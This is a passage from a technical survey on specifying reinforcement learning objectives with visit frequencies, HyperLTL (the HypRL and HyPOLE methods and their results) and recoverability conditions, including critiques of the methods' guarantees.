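For policies that look only at the current state, Subramani and colleagues prove that a function of the trace distribution can express exactly as much as a function of *visit frequencies*, which measure how often the policy makes each transition on (discounted) average. Two such policies with the same visit frequencies make the same choices in every state they visit, so they also have the same trace distribution. *Convex reinforcement learning* optimises functions of the visit frequencies that can be nonlinear but must satisfy a convexity condition. For example, the objective can be to maximise how often the agent visits whichever of two places it visits less.

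Policies with memory can have the same visit frequencies but different traces. Suppose an agent gives one hospital bed a day to town a or town b. One policy tosses a coin every day. The other tosses it only on the first day and gives every bed to the town it picks. Each town gets half the beds on average under both policies, so a function of the visit frequencies can't distinguish them. But every run of the second policy is as one-sided as a run of the north office, which accepted only one group at a time.

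Suppose we score a policy by the smaller of the two towns' shares. How one-sided the second policy looks then depends on how many runs we pool before scoring it.

| What the score applies to | Average score of the second policy |
|---|---|
| One run | 0 |
| Two runs pooled | 0.25 |
| Ten runs pooled | 0.38 |
| The expected shares | 0.5 |

If the agent will run only once, the first row applies, and an objective based on expected shares is misleading. Applying the function to each run separately gives an expected score of whole traces, which can't express more than the second rung of the ladder, but applying it after averaging can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive objectives in their comparison are intractable to optimise in general.

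### Learning from a HyperLTL formula

Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HypRL*, train agents on HyperLTL formulas. In one of their tasks, a firefighter has to put out three fires on a grid and a medic has to rescue two victims. The two must stay close together, and the medic may enter a burning cell only after the firefighter has put out the fire there. The formula has the form ∀τ₁. ∃τ₂. ψ, meaning that for every path of the firefighter there is a path of the medic that fits it. HypRL turns the formula into a reward as follows:

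1. It replaces "there is a trace τ₂" with a function f that produces a suitable τ₂ from τ₁, known as a *Skolem function*. The formula then says that some f works for every τ₁, and the medic's policy has to learn f.
2. It replaces true and false with a number, the *robustness*, which measures how far the traces are from violating or satisfying the formula. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the values they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest.
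3. It zips the traces together, as in self-composition, and after each step pays the robustness of the combined trace so far as the reward.
4. It trains a neural network on this reward with a standard algorithm.

For example, suppose two robots must reach their goals without colliding. The value of being at a goal is 1 minus the distance to it, and the value of avoiding a collision is the distance between the robots minus 1. If the robots have come no closer than 3 and 2 squares to their goals, and no closer than 4 squares to each other, the three values are −2, −1 and 3. The reward is the smallest of these, −2. If the first robot then gets within 2 squares of its goal, the reward rises to −1, so the robots get feedback before they arrive.

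Hsu and colleagues used four maps of this task to compare HypRL with an existing algorithm, CQ-learning, both alone and with a shield that blocks unsafe moves. The table gives average steps to the goals and average collisions after 1,000 training episodes.

| Map | CQ-learning | With shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 | 7.6 steps, 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 | 11.9 steps, 0.53 |
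| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 | 12.5 steps, 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 | 23.2 steps, 0 |

HypRL was fastest on three maps, but on two of those it collided more often than CQ-learning alone. The shield prevented every collision. In the other tasks, the baseline was the same learning algorithm with hand-written rewards. On a 3 by 3 wildfire grid, HypRL reduced the steps needed to rescue the victims from 787 to 144. On a 5 by 5 grid, it needed about 8,060 steps, and the baseline failed to rescue them within 10,000. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine collects treasure, HypRL collected about three to ten times as much per step as the baseline. It also found more solutions to small cases of the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching dominoes that no algorithm can solve in general.

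According to the paper's theorems, a policy that is optimal for this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The theorems don't establish that training finds such a policy. Their proof also relies on a step from the highest expected robustness to the highest probability of satisfaction, but the policy with the highest expected robustness may not be the most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose a robot starts 21 squares from its goal. One route gets it there with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck at the start, so its long-run average reward per step is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−20) = −1.1. Another route always ends 2 squares short, so it never satisfies the formula, yet its long-run average reward is higher, at −1.

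The meaning of "for every trace" changes too. HypRL also trains the policy that produces τ₁, so the formula has to hold only for that policy's traces, not for everything the firefighter could do. The policies take the state of all the traces as input. If we trained two copies of the display agent to satisfy observational determinism, both could learn to show the first copy's secret, so their displays would always match but would leak it. None of the tests concerned secrecy.

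### Several agents with partial observation

*HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that each see only part of the world. The algorithm uses the full state to compute the robustness during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. The medic's policy still needs the firefighter's path as input to f, so a second neural network learns to predict that path from what the medic has seen.

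The score depends on the quantifiers. Suppose the firefighter and the medic each have two sampled runs, and three of the four possible pairs satisfy the condition. Then "for all pairs" scores 0.75. "For every run of the firefighter there is a run of the medic" scores 1, because each of the firefighter's runs satisfies the condition with at least one of the medic's.

The main tests used battles from the computer game StarCraft II, with formulas that describe tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy. The baselines were the same learning algorithms with the game's usual hand-written rewards.

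| Scenario | Win rate with HyPOLE | Win rate with usual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, one of the hardest maps | about 60% | under 5% |
| Eight marines, noisy observations | up to 25% | 0% |
| Mixed units with medical support, noisy observations | up to about 35% | under 10% |

These figures are for the learning algorithms that gained most. On another map, where five marines face six, HyPOLE did about as well as the baselines. The corridor formula also specifies that the agents should hold the narrow passage, so part of the gain there probably comes from a human's knowledge of the game. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of a formula that encourages agents to shoot, the win rate fell almost to zero. Changing "for all" to "there is" for the medical unit improved the results on the mixed-units map. In one wildfire scenario, the same kind of change let training settle after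 500,000 steps instead of 800,000.

HyPOLE's guarantee depends on more assumptions than HypRL's. During training, the algorithm must reconstruct the true path from the observations, and the second network must predict the other agents' paths accurately. Training must also find the best possible value function for the team, and the team must maximise this function when each agent maximises its own part. The method does not check whether these assumptions hold for a trained network. The proof also again equates maximising expected robustness with maximising the probability of satisfaction. Anyone who needs assurance has to check the finished policy separately, for example by model checking if a finite model of the environment is available.

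### Learning to keep a way back open

HyperLTL can't express "always recoverable" on visible traces, so neither method can learn it from them. No published method seems to train an agent in an unknown environment on AG EF p or a similar nested condition. *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving* (2024) infers CTL formulas from example models, so it learns a formula rather than a policy. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017) and *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) compute policies for conditions with one probability nested inside another, such as "there is always at least an even chance of getting home". But they start from a known model, and they restrict the problem because its general form is undecidable.

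Skalse and Abate come closest to giving a learning agent such a value as its objective. They define *modal* tasks, in which success depends partly on what the agent could have done. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such tasks, and they sketch a way to learn many of them. In a single known environment, a designer could reward the agent for being in states from which it can return. But if the agent can return from state t in one environment and not in another, a reward for the step from s to t can't be right in both, because it has the same value in each.

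A practical substitute is to train a second policy whose only task is to return home, and to penalise the first policy for entering states from which the second is likely to fail. The return policies of Moldovan and Abbeel and the relative reachability penalty both work roughly like this. This method also misses the trap if the agent sees only the postcards, and even an agent that sees the full state may have to enter the trap to learn that there is no way out.
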